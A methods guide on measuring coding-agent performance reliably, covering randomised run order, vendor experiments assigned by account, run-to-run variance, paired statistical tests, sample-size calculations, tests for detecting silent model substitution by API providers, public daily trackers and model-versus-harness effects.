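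Reusing old results as a baseline is the same mistake, because someone who tested prompt A in October and runs only prompt B in November has still run all of A before all of B. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) lists the speed at which coding agents change as one of the perils of studying them. The remedy is a concurrent control, which means running the baseline again over the same period as the new prompt.

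### Interleaving, random order and blocks

*Conducting Repeatable Experiments in Highly Variable Cloud Computing Environments* (Abedi and Brecht, 2017) tested how often the sequential design produces false differences. Abedi and Brecht took a month of hourly benchmark scores from Amazon's cloud servers, labelled 20 consecutive scores "A" and the next 20 "B", and checked whether the two 95% confidence intervals overlapped. Both labels referred to the same benchmark on the same type of machine, so any difference was false. In 12 of the 14 data sets, between 4% and 15% of the comparisons showed a false difference, compared with about 0.5% expected under stable conditions. In the worst case, the same system appeared 37.8% faster under one label than under the other.

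The scores date from 2010 and measure speed, so they are a poor guide to how large these errors would be for coding tools, but the order of runs can bias a comparison of coding tools in the same way. Strict alternation (A, B, A, B) removed most of the false differences. It failed in one data set where, for a few days, the odd-numbered hours were mostly slower than the even-numbered ones, so one label got most of the slow hours. Putting A and B in a new random order within each short block of time removed the false differences there too.

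In a study of prompts, the simplest block is a single task. The researcher flips a coin to decide which prompt goes first, runs the task with that prompt, and then runs it with the other. An 80-run study of 40 tasks could cover eight randomly assigned tasks a day for five days. Each day would have eight runs of each prompt, so a change to the tool on Wednesday could not systematically favour either one. If the budget allows repeats, running every task every day is better, because the researcher can then tell whether the tool performed worse on a given day or the tasks were harder.

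Interruptions can undo this balance. In the example above, if three quarters of prompt A's runs fell in week one and three quarters of prompt B's fell in week two, half of the false difference would return. If an outage stops prompt B's run just after prompt A has finished, the researcher should therefore repeat both.

Another option is to run both prompts at the same time. *Duet Benchmarking, Improving Measurement Accuracy in the Cloud* describes running ordinary programs side by side on a shared machine so that interference affects both. The method made measurements 2.3 to 12.5 times more accurate on one group of benchmarks. The gain would probably be smaller for coding tools, because two simultaneous requests can go to different servers. Two agents on one machine can also compete for memory, so each needs its own reserved share.

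Interleaving can bias the comparison when one run affects the next. For example, if prompt B had triggered OpenAI's account-level cybersecurity checks in February 2026, later runs of prompt A could also have gone to the weaker model. The comparison would then have understated the harm prompt B caused.

A null test can check the whole procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) runs one by comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. In a study of prompts, the researcher could add an exact copy of prompt A as a third condition. If the results for A and its copy differed by more than chance would explain, that would point to a fault in the schedule or the analysis.

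### When a change affects one prompt more than the other

Suppose the hidden change in week two is an instruction to be brief, and prompt B asks for a careful explanation before each edit. The instruction lowers prompt B's fix rate to 69% and leaves prompt A's at 75%. The tool's average still falls from 75% to 72%, but the difference between the prompts is no longer zero when their runs are interleaved.

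| Hidden change | Prompt | Week one | Week two | Interleaved result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affects both equally | A | 75% | 72% | 73.5% |
| | B | 75% | 72% | 73.5% |
| Affects only prompt B | A | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| | B | 75% | 69% | 72% |

The 3-point difference in the second case is a correct average over the two weeks but a poor guide to week three, because the real difference was zero before the change and 6 points after it. More runs would only make that average more precise. Blocking by day at least lets the researcher compare the prompts before and after a suspected change, but detecting a shift in the difference between the prompts takes about four times as many runs as detecting an average difference of the same size.

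The researcher's own machines can also bias the comparison, as Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* shows. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with the same Claude model and harness but six different settings for computing resources. The strictest stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting (p < 0.01).

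Part of this gain came from fewer crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest limit to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, but the success rate barely changed (p = 0.40), because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources helped the agent solve tasks. On one statistics task, some models installed a large set of Python libraries and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory. A tight memory limit could likewise lower the success rate more when the prompt tells the agent to run the full test suite than when it doesn't.

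The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Across 227 problems with 10 runs each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends giving each container a guaranteed allocation and a separate, higher limit. It found that a limit of three times the recommended resources worked well for Terminal-Bench. Its staff have noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because response times do, but they haven't measured this formally. They suggest running public evaluations at several times and on several days.

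### The account problem

Interleaving spreads the runs over time, but they may all come from one account. If a vendor assigns its experiments by account, even a thousand runs from that account sample only one assignment.

Vendors commonly assign test variants by account. When Anthropic's pricing page dropped Claude Code from the Pro plan, Willison quoted the company's head of growth describing the change as a test on about 2% of new sign-ups. According to a summary on the site Recoleta, the plan-mode test of March 2026 had more than one variant, and the strictest capped plans at 40 lines.

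Claude Code may assign users to experiment groups by device or organisation, not only by account. In *Claude Code Feature Flags Dumper*, CplusHua used reverse engineering to extract 178 flags from Claude Code, along with the user details that the client sends when it requests their values. These include a device ID, an account ID and an organisation ID. The flags run on GrowthBook. According to its documentation, each experiment has a "hash attribute", which determines a user's group, and the same value always gives the same group in a given experiment. If the attribute is the organisation, five colleagues' accounts could all be in one group. If it is the device, a fresh container for every task might count as a new device each time. CplusHua's list doesn't establish which attribute Anthropic uses for which experiment.

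Suppose a vendor puts 10% of accounts in a test group where the fix rate is 6 points lower. A thousand independent runs from one account give a sampling standard error of about 1.4 points, so the result looks precise. But if that account is in the test group, the result will be about 5 points too low for the average user, and another 9,000 runs from the same account won't correct it. With five accounts, there is a 59% chance that none are in the test group. It takes 22 accounts to have a 90% chance of including at least one that is, or 114 if the test covers only 2% of accounts.

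Even five accounts are useful. If the two prompts' results differ by a similar amount on all five, the difference probably doesn't depend on a vendor experiment that splits users evenly. If one account gives a very different result, the researcher has a reason to compare its request logs with those of the others. The researcher should still run both prompts on every account.

Using more accounts doesn't help with a change that reaches every user, and new accounts may not resemble older ones if the vendor experiments on new sign-ups. The accounts also need to be the same type, because the features available in Claude Code depend on how the user signs in, according to Anthropic's documentation.

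### How much identical runs vary

Even with one account and no hidden changes, the same prompt gives different results on the same task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They ran all 500 tasks ten times with each combination of three open-weight models, two harnesses and two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the server picks the next token. At zero, the server should always pick the most probable token, so identical requests should give identical output.

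The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation. Small rounding differences on the server were enough to make the runs diverge. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model had to add a method to a class in Django, a Python web framework. The two outputs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the code. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

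| Source | What ran | Repeats | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-agent* (2024) | GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite | 6 | Standard deviation of 0.49 points |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified | 10 per configuration | Standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points |
| *AgentLens* (2026) | GLM-5.1 on 32 test points | 5 | Standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point quality index |

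Results on individual tasks can vary a lot between runs even when the total score barely changes. The six runs in *SWE-agent* all scored between 17% and 19%, but the agent solved 33% of the tasks in at least one run. In *AgentLens*, the agent passed 15 of the 32 test points every time, failed one every time, and gave mixed results on the other 16. A researcher who runs each task once and then studies the individual failures to learn about a prompt may be trying to explain failures that happened by chance.

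None of these measurements came from Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, and the harnesses that Bjarnason and colleagues used don't compact long conversations. Commercial tools could vary either more or less than these measurements show. The safest course is to run part of the study several times with nothing changed and measure the variation directly.

### Why repeats are not independent

Repeating a task gives less information than adding a new one, because some tasks are easy for an agent and others are too hard for it. Devstral-2, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 63.5% of tasks on average in their smaller harness. If every run had an independent 63.5% chance of success, the model would solve about 10% of tasks in all five runs, but it solved 49%.

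*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which is the variation between runs of the same task, from data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks. Repeating runs reduces only prediction noise. The standard deviations in the table above also measure only prediction noise, so they are too small to serve as error bars for a claim about coding tasks in general.

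Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against treating repeated runs of a task as if each were a separate task. In Miller's example, the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the average score from 40 tasks with 25 runs each has a standard error of 4.7 points. Treating the same data as 1,000 independent runs gives 1.6 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

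Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, even where the tool allows it, because this changes the system under test. It can also turn prediction noise, which averaging would remove, into data noise that remains after averaging.

### Paired tests and mixed models

When both prompts run on the same tasks, the researcher should compare them task by task. This removes most of the noise from task difficulty, since a hard task is usually hard with either prompt. For one run per task and prompt, the standard method is McNemar's test, which ignores the tasks where both prompts give the same result and checks whether the remaining tasks favor one prompt by more than chance would be likely to produce.

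Suppose prompt A fixes 22 of 40 tests and prompt B fixes 28, with the runs properly interleaved. Very different patterns of results can produce these totals.

| Outcome on a task | Few disagreements | More disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both prompts fix it | 22 | 19 |
| Only prompt A fixes it | 0 | 3 |
| Only prompt B fixes it | 6 | 9 |
| Neither fixes it | 12 | 9 |
| Exact McNemar test | p = 0.03 | p = 0.15 |

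An unpaired test would give about p = 0.17 for both patterns. Agents often give mixed results on the same task, so the second pattern is much more likely, and six extra fixes out of 40 would usually be weak evidence.

McNemar's test in this form doesn't handle repeats. With several runs per task, the researcher can calculate each prompt's fix rate on each task, subtract one from the other, and bootstrap the differences. To do this, the researcher draws 40 tasks at random from the original 40, allowing duplicates, averages their differences, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. The researcher has to draw whole tasks with all their runs, because drawing single runs would again treat the repeats as independent.

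A study with several accounts and days needs a mixed model, which estimates the prompt's effect while allowing for variation between tasks, accounts and days. If *p* is the chance of a fix, one suitable model is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + effect of prompt B + task + account + day + (task × prompt) + (account × prompt)

The last two terms let the prompt's effect vary by task and account. Without them, the model would treat the effect as constant and could understate the uncertainty. Even with them, two or three accounts are too few to estimate the variation between accounts well.

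Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted statistical models of this kind to 30,859 agent runs, with terms for the task, the AI model and the harness. Most benchmarks had only two or three harnesses. The researchers calculated that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the AI model rankings by at most 0.097, on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarly, adding tasks reduces the noise from tasks but not the noise from having few accounts.

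### How many runs a study needs

The number of runs depends mostly on the size of the difference the study needs to detect. For independent runs, the usual formula for each condition is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 corresponds to a power (the chance of detecting a real difference of that size) of 80%. For a drop from 75% to 72%, the formula gives about 3,390 runs per condition, or 6,780 in all. For a drop from 75% to 65%, it gives about 330 per condition, because the number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

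Pairing reduces the number of tasks needed. Wang compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), about half what it would be for independent runs. Detecting the 3-point drop would then take about 1,700 tasks, each run once per condition.

Most researchers have fewer than 1,700 tasks, so they may want to run each task more times instead. Whether that works depends on how much the difference between the two conditions varies from task to task. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, Wang tested two training runs that started from the same model and found that the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. Two similar prompts in the same tool might have a similar ratio. The table applies Wang's ratio to the 3-point drop.

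| Design | Tasks | Runs per task in each condition | Total runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 3,390 per condition | 1 | 3,390 |
| Paired | 1,700 | 1 | 1,700 |
| Paired with repeats | 460 | 4 | 1,840 |
| Paired with more repeats | 210 | 10 | 2,100 |

Repeats therefore reduce the number of tasks needed but not the total number of runs. With 40 tasks and the same ratio, a paired study could detect a difference of about 20 points with one run per task in each condition and about 7 points with ten. Even with unlimited repeats, it could not reliably detect a difference much below 3 points if the claim is about tasks in general. This limit would be higher if the difference between the two conditions varied more from task to task. Under Miller's more cautious assumption, detecting a 3-point difference requires 969 questions even after all prediction noise is removed.

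A researcher who only wants to know whether prompt A beats prompt B on one fixed set of tasks can ignore data noise, and so needs fewer runs. With the median variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, about four full runs of SWE-bench Verified per condition would be enough to detect a 3-point difference on those 500 tasks.

The researcher should do this calculation before the study, ideally using the variation measured in a small pilot. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, can do it by formula or by simulation. The simulation accounts for tasks that are hard under both conditions. The library can also correct for testing several prompts at once, which otherwise raises the chance that one of them looks better by luck.

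These calculations assume that the order of the runs has removed any bias. In the opening example, where the tool dropped from 75% to 72% between weeks, a sequential study with 3,390 independent runs per prompt would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between two equally good prompts. More runs would increase that chance.

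## Testing whether the model or service has changed

Interleaving stops a hidden change from favouring one prompt, but it doesn't detect the change. If Claude Code got worse on Wednesday, the week's average would be a poor measure of its performance both before and after the change. A researcher who knew the date could report the two periods separately.

Statisticians test for a change in the model or service with a two-sample test. The researcher collects one sample of outputs from the current service and another from a reference, using the same prompts and settings. The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution. A single changed answer does not show that the service has changed, because identical requests can produce different outputs even when it hasn't. The test therefore checks whether the samples differ by more than random sampling would explain.

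### Choosing a reference

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a researcher can run a copy locally and compare its answers with a provider's. Outsiders can't do this with Opus 5.5, so they have to use the service's own earlier output as the reference. This comparison can show that the service has changed since then, but not that it was working properly at the start. Someone who collected a Sonnet 4 reference on 31 August 2025, when Anthropic's misrouting peaked, might later have mistaken the repair for a fault.

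### Measuring the distance between two samples

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built a test that works with either kind of reference. They define the similarity of two answers to the same prompt as the number of positions where both have the same token. The distance between the samples, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is then:

distance = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the service) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

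Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two answers from the service, but a reference answer and a service answer match at only 9. Ignoring a scaling factor, the distance between the two samples is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To check whether 6 is more than chance would produce, the researcher shuffles the answers between the samples many times, recalculating the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of at least 6, the test flags a possible change.

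In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting models that had been quantized (stored with fewer bits per weight to save money) or that put a hidden watermark in their text. The test could also detect that Llama-3 8B had received extra training on code, even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. Changes to a model's coding can therefore be detectable in text unrelated to code.

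Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one Llama model, against the weights Meta had published. They found that 11 of the endpoints differed.

### Tests that need a local copy

A provider could recognise a test that sends the same prompt ten times and answer it with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this repetition in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* by sending 100 ordinary prompts to the service once each. They also generate 100 answers to each prompt with a local copy of the model.

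The local copy then scores every answer. For each token in the answer, it ranks all possible tokens by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. If the service runs the same model, its score is equally likely to fall at any position among the 100 local scores, so over many prompts the positions should be spread evenly. With a substitute model, they tend to cluster. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the positions are from an even spread.

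The researchers averaged the test's power over every possible share of substituted answers, from none to all. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three models. For 8-bit versions it was between 0.05 and 0.13, close to the 0.05 expected from false alarms alone. The test was much better at detecting hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's safety limits, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90.

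Honest providers also run the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, and a test that doesn't account for these settings will wrongly flag some of those providers. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test designed to distinguish such settings from partial substitution. A setting shifts all the answers, whereas sending 10% of requests to a cheaper model adds a few odd answers to an otherwise normal batch.

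Their test scores each answer with a local copy of the claimed model:

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*²

The sums run over the tokens in the answer. *s* is a token's surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns it), *H* is the expected surprisal at that point, and *σ*² is the variance of the surprisal there. The researcher finds the single temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero in total, which removes most of the shared shift, and then counts the odd answers, those with *z* above 3. Running the same procedure on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the model sets the alarm threshold, which was between 5 and 8 odd answers out of 200, depending on the model and the length of the answers. With 10% substitution, about 20 of the 200 answers would come from the other model.

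The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints, within the researchers' 10% limit. When 10% of answers came from a substitute, the test detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, model and answer length. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In the worst case, replacing a quarter of the answers with that older release raised an alarm only 7% of the time, even with 400 requests. A provider could therefore reduce its risk of detection by substituting a close relative of the advertised model.

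Mei and colleagues also adapted the two older tests to allow for the same range of honest settings, but neither adapted test had any power to detect 10% substitution. The adapted distance test used only two answers per prompt in the main comparison, but a separate check with ten also detected nothing. Allowing for honest variation makes false accusations rarer but can leave a test unable to detect small substitutions.

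*API-TAIL* assumes a provider chooses the model independently for each request. Real routing can be sticky, as it was in Anthropic's 2025 fault, so 200 requests that all reach one server could miss a problem on another. Spreading the requests over separate sessions and several hours would reduce this risk.

### Cheap tests against a service's own past

Running a full benchmark every day is expensive. The Daily-Bench project tracked five models this way and stopped after 40 days because of the cost. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper method that works without the model's weights or token probabilities.

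The method uses what Chauvin and colleagues call border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied. Even at temperature zero, tiny rounding differences decide which of the two appears. Even a very small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and then the same token appears every time.

To find border inputs, the researchers sent very short random prompts three times each and kept those that gave more than one answer. They sampled five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, and three times each at every later check. If two tokens are equally likely, three samples will all match by chance a quarter of the time, so one prompt alone would give too many false alarms. All five prompts would do this in the same check only about once in 1,000 checks.

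On a benchmark of small, deliberate changes to open models, the method separated changed from unchanged models about as well as the next-best black-box method, at a thirtieth of the cost. The researchers then checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model. For most of the others, no independent evidence shows what changed. All the endpoints were cheap, so the result doesn't show how often Anthropic or OpenAI change their leading models.

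The method also needs access to the first token the model produces. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, which is a serious limitation for coding models that reason before they answer.

| Test | Access it needs | Size and cost | False alarms | How a provider could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: distance between samples | Text only; the reference can be the service's past | 200–250 requests; under $1 | Set at 1% or 5%; 8–14% when Zhu and colleagues moved a model to another type of chip | Recognise repeated prompts, or substitute only a small share of answers |
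| Zhu and colleagues: rank among local answers | Text and a local copy | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers | Set at 5%; 6–9% on another type of chip | Send prompts likely to give unusual scores to the genuine model (untested) |
| Mei and colleagues: count of odd answers | Text and a local copy | 200 requests; under $0.16 and 2–8 minutes on one chip | At most 6.9% on honest endpoints | Substitute the previous release of the same model |
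| Chauvin and colleagues: border inputs | First output token at the lowest temperature; the service's past | 15 short requests per check; $0.52 a year for hourly checks | Depends on the threshold; about 0.1% if all five prompts must collapse | Hide the reasoning, or recognise the odd prompts |

### Changed behaviour and changed ability

An alarm from any of these tests means only that the outputs are different, not that the model has become worse. People easily confuse the two, as they did in a 2023 dispute. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou) tested two releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several months apart. According to *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025), performance changed significantly, improving on some tasks and worsening on others. Coding was among the tasks with a reported drop, and many readers took the 2023 study as proof that ChatGPT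 was getting worse.

Critics replied that much of the coding drop came from formatting marks that the newer release added around its code. Chat windows use these marks to display code in a separate box. A script that runs the whole reply as a program will fail on them, even if the code between them is correct.

The change in behaviour could have broken software that relied on the old format, but it was poor evidence that the model had become worse at programming. A researcher can distinguish a format change from a loss of ability by scoring each reply twice, once as it arrived and once after removing the marks. If only the first score falls, the format has changed but the model's programming ability probably hasn't.

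Statistical tests can make the same mistake. The distance test raised an alarm every time Zhu and colleagues applied it to a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. Once they put the space back, the alarm rate fell to 21%.

Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure explained about 39% of the variation in how much two services differed in accuracy on a set of short programming problems. Some services were far apart by this measure but had similarly low accuracy, including a pair in which one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

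Ability can also fall without changing the pass rate, as when Claude corrected its own mistakes during Anthropic's 2025 faults.

### What is lost inside a coding tool

These tests assume that the researcher controls the model's entire input and can see its entire output. Neither is true of a coding tool.

Coding tools normally don't let the user set the temperature, so a researcher can't create the conditions that border inputs need. They don't show token probabilities either, which rules out another group of inexpensive tests. Zhu and colleagues and Mei and colleagues instead calculate the probabilities with a local copy of the model, but nobody outside Anthropic has a copy of Opus 5.5.

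Hidden instructions cause a different problem, because an update to the system prompt or the tool descriptions changes the distribution of answers even if the model stays the same. In the *API-TAIL* experiments, one provider openly added its own system prompt to every request, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A text test run through Claude Code might raise an alarm after every change to the system prompt, including harmless ones.

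Tool calls also make outputs harder to compare. In two runs of the same task, the tool may read different files, and the model then receives different inputs at every later step. The final texts could share almost nothing even though both runs fixed the bug, so counting matching tokens would be meaningless.

A researcher can keep the input fixed by saving one complete request from the tool's logs and sending it repeatedly to the vendor's API, if the API accepts it. The distance test can then compare the first responses from different days. This method could have revealed some of Anthropic's server faults in 2025, but it would have missed all three Claude Code changes of spring 2026, which didn't affect the API.

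### Check tasks and alarm thresholds

In practice, the researcher can instead run a fixed set of check tasks through the tool at regular intervals throughout the study. These runs should use the same client version, account type and effort level as the main runs. The tasks should be private, so that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training and the vendor can't easily recognise the tasks.

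The tasks need to resemble the use the study makes claims about. For interactive programming, at least one session should sit idle for more than an hour, to catch faults like Claude Code's reasoning bug. Another should be long enough for the harness to compact it.

Grading by running tests on the final code avoids most formatting problems. The researcher should also record the number of model calls, tokens, files read and edits, because these can change while the pass rate stays the same. Dima and colleagues do something similar with prose, comparing the distributions of features such as vocabulary and emotional tone. Each extra measure adds another chance of a false alarm, so they describe the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With five measures and an overall level of 5%, each measure is tested at 1%.

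The same correction applies to repeated checks. Suppose a researcher runs ten check tasks five times each on every working day. The first week provides a baseline of 250 runs with a 60% pass rate, and the researcher compares each of the next 20 working days with that baseline. If each comparison has a 5% false-alarm rate and the comparisons are roughly independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The table uses the usual formula for independent runs to show how far the pass rate would have to move to trigger an alarm.

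| Comparison with the baseline | Runs in each new sample | Threshold without correction | Threshold with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day, 20 times | 50 | 15 points | 23 points |
| Every week, 4 times | 250 | 9 points | 11 points |

These thresholds are higher than necessary when the same tasks recur, because differences in difficulty between tasks no longer add noise. If the tool always passes four of the ten tasks, always fails two and passes the other four half the time, the corrected weekly threshold falls from 11 points to about 7. The researcher can calculate the lower threshold from the data by shuffling each task's runs between the baseline and the new week, as in the distance test. If baseline days differ from one another by more than sampling explains, the threshold has to be higher.

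A small but lasting decline is easier to detect by combining results across days. A cumulative sum chart adds up each day's shortfall from the baseline, minus a small allowance, and resets to zero whenever the total would become negative. With 50 runs a day, the daily standard error in this example is about 7 points. If the allowance is half a standard error and the alarm threshold is four standard errors, the chart takes about eight days on average to detect a lasting 7-point drop and gives a false alarm about once in 340 days. The corrected daily comparison would typically take more than six weeks to detect the same drop. These figures assume an accurately known baseline, so a longer baseline period is worthwhile.

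An affordable set of check tasks can detect only fairly large changes. Detecting a 3-point drop takes thousands of runs, so random ordering remains the main protection against small changes.

The researcher should decide before the study how to respond to an alarm. A sensible plan is to repeat the check tasks immediately, compare the request logs and model names with earlier ones, and analyse the runs before and after the suspected date separately. The main analysis should still include all the runs, because discarding "bad" days after seeing the results would let the researcher choose, perhaps unintentionally, the days that favour one prompt.

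### Public daily trackers

Several people already run check tasks on coding tools and publish the results. The best-known example is MarginLab's Claude Code tracker, which runs 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab as saying that it has no affiliation with the model vendors and always uses the latest release of Claude Code.

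That design is good for following the product as users get it. It is less useful for finding the cause of a fall in performance, which could be either a client update or a change on Anthropic's servers. A researcher who has frozen the client may also be using a different version from the tracker's.

*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, an article on an AI news site, gives the change needed for statistical significance at the 5% level as 13.8 points for a day's 50 runs, 4.8 points for 350 runs and 2.3 points for 1,400. The daily threshold matches the formula for independent runs, but the same formula gives about 5.2 and 2.6 points for the other two, so those look slightly too low. They could still be reasonable if the same tasks recur every day, for the reason given above. None of the three is high enough to allow for the extra false alarms that come from testing daily over several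 months.

MarginLab's developer has acknowledged that the daily intervals are too wide to be very useful and that weekly results are more sensitive. Cost limits the number of daily tasks, since running 50 a day through the API would have cost $100 to $150 in early 2026. If a fault lasts only two days, the tracker completes only about 100 runs, enough to detect a change of roughly 10 points. Anthropic introduced one such fault in Claude Code's harness on 26 January 2026 and rolled it back on 28 January.

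Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* describes another tracker based on SWE-Bench-Pro. The tracker uses each model's median pass rate over the first 14 days after release as its baseline, which avoids judging a new model against an old one. Claude Code's baseline rose from about 54% with Opus 4.6 to about 65% with Opus 4.7. Codex stayed between 54% and 58% across three models.

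Brown also reports a recent decline in Claude Code's score, to about 52% on the latest day, and calls it real because it passed the 5% significance threshold. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, with a test every day for 95 days, about five days would pass that threshold by chance. The post doesn't give the daily sample size, but with 50 tasks, a 13-point fall would be almost exactly at the threshold. Brown says a whole week was below the baseline, which would be much better evidence, but applies the significance test only to the latest day. Brown sells access to competing models, and the post recommends being ready to switch between them.

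The 11-point rise between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 is more convincing, because Brown reports that the higher rate lasted for a month. Brown concludes that the model got better, but the result is for Claude Code as a whole, and the harness around the model was changing over the same period.

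## Separating the model's contribution from the harness's

A researcher needs a crossed design to find out whether the model or the harness caused a rise like the one in Brown's tracker. In this design, several models each run in several harnesses on the same tasks, so the researcher can compare two models in the same harness and two harnesses running the same model.

### Model effect, harness effect and interaction

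Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, use the standard formula for a crossed design. With *M* for the model and *H* for the harness, it is:

*score*(*M*, *H*) = average + *a*(*M*) + *b*(*H*) + *c*(*M*, *H*) + noise

The average covers every combination of model and harness. The model effect, *a*(*M*), is the model's mean score across all the harnesses minus that average. The harness effect, *b*(*H*), is the harness's mean score across all the models minus the same average. The interaction, *c*(*M*, *H*), is what remains of a pair's typical score after subtracting the average and the two effects. If the interaction is zero for every pair, switching harnesses changes every model's score by the same number of points; otherwise, the change depends on the model. The noise is the variation between repeated runs of the same pair, and a study that runs each pair only once can't distinguish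 the noise from the interaction.

Public leaderboards provide some ready-made examples. Teams submit entries to SWE-bench Verified with a model and harness of their choice, and the organisers publish which of the 500 tasks each entry solved. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, compared entries that shared a model or a harness. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a harness from the software company EPAM solved 95 more tasks than SWE-agent, a research harness. With Claude 4 Sonnet, it solved 51 more. The interaction is the difference between the two leads:

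95 − 51 = 44 tasks

EPAM's average lead is 73 tasks, but the real lead was 22 higher with one model and 22 lower with the other. (In the formula, each of the four values of *c* is 11 tasks above or below zero.)

The figure of 44 depends heavily on the result for EPAM with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. EPAM submitted three entries with that model at different dates, which solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Liu and colleagues used the average, 263, compared with 168 for SWE-agent. Using a single EPAM entry instead could have reversed the sign of the interaction.

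| EPAM entry with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lead over SWE-agent | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, 198 tasks | 30 | −21 |
| Average of three, 263 tasks | 95 | 44 |
| Highest, 314 tasks | 146 | 95 |

The interaction of 44 is statistically significant (p = 0.0035 after correction), but the test accounts only for the choice of tasks, not for differences between entries with the same labels.

### The leaderboard audit

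Liu and colleagues tested nine interactions of this kind among 134 entries, and six were significant after correction. In two of them, the better harness changed with the model. For example, EPAM's harness beat Agentless, another research harness, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to it with GPT-4o. Someone who tested only one of these models would have recommended the wrong harness for the other.

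Scores for a single model also varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks depending on which of nine harnesses it ran in, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The top thirty entries on the whole leaderboard span only 8.8 points, so an entry's rank is weak evidence of its model's ability.

Part of that 29.8-point range isn't due to the harness. Five combinations of model and harness had repeated entries, and these differed by a median of 27 tasks, or 5.4 points. By chance alone, the range of nine scores would also be roughly 2.6 times the gap between two. If most of the repeats were pairs, nine equally good harnesses could therefore show a range of about 70 tasks. The observed range was 149 tasks, so the choice of harness probably did matter, but by less than the full range suggests.

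The audit is observational, too. Teams choose the model and harness together, and a team with a good harness may also put more work into its entry, so Liu and colleagues don't treat the differences as causal. They had to leave out 54% of the entries because those entries didn't name exactly one model in a usable form.

### Dividing the variance

Variance shares use all the entries, whereas a range depends only on the two most extreme. They estimate how much of the spread in ability comes from differences between models, harnesses and particular model-harness pairs.

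Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, estimated these shares with an item-response model, a method from educational testing that measures the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. Here, each leaderboard entry is a test taker and each task is a question. If *p* is the chance that an entry solves a task, then:

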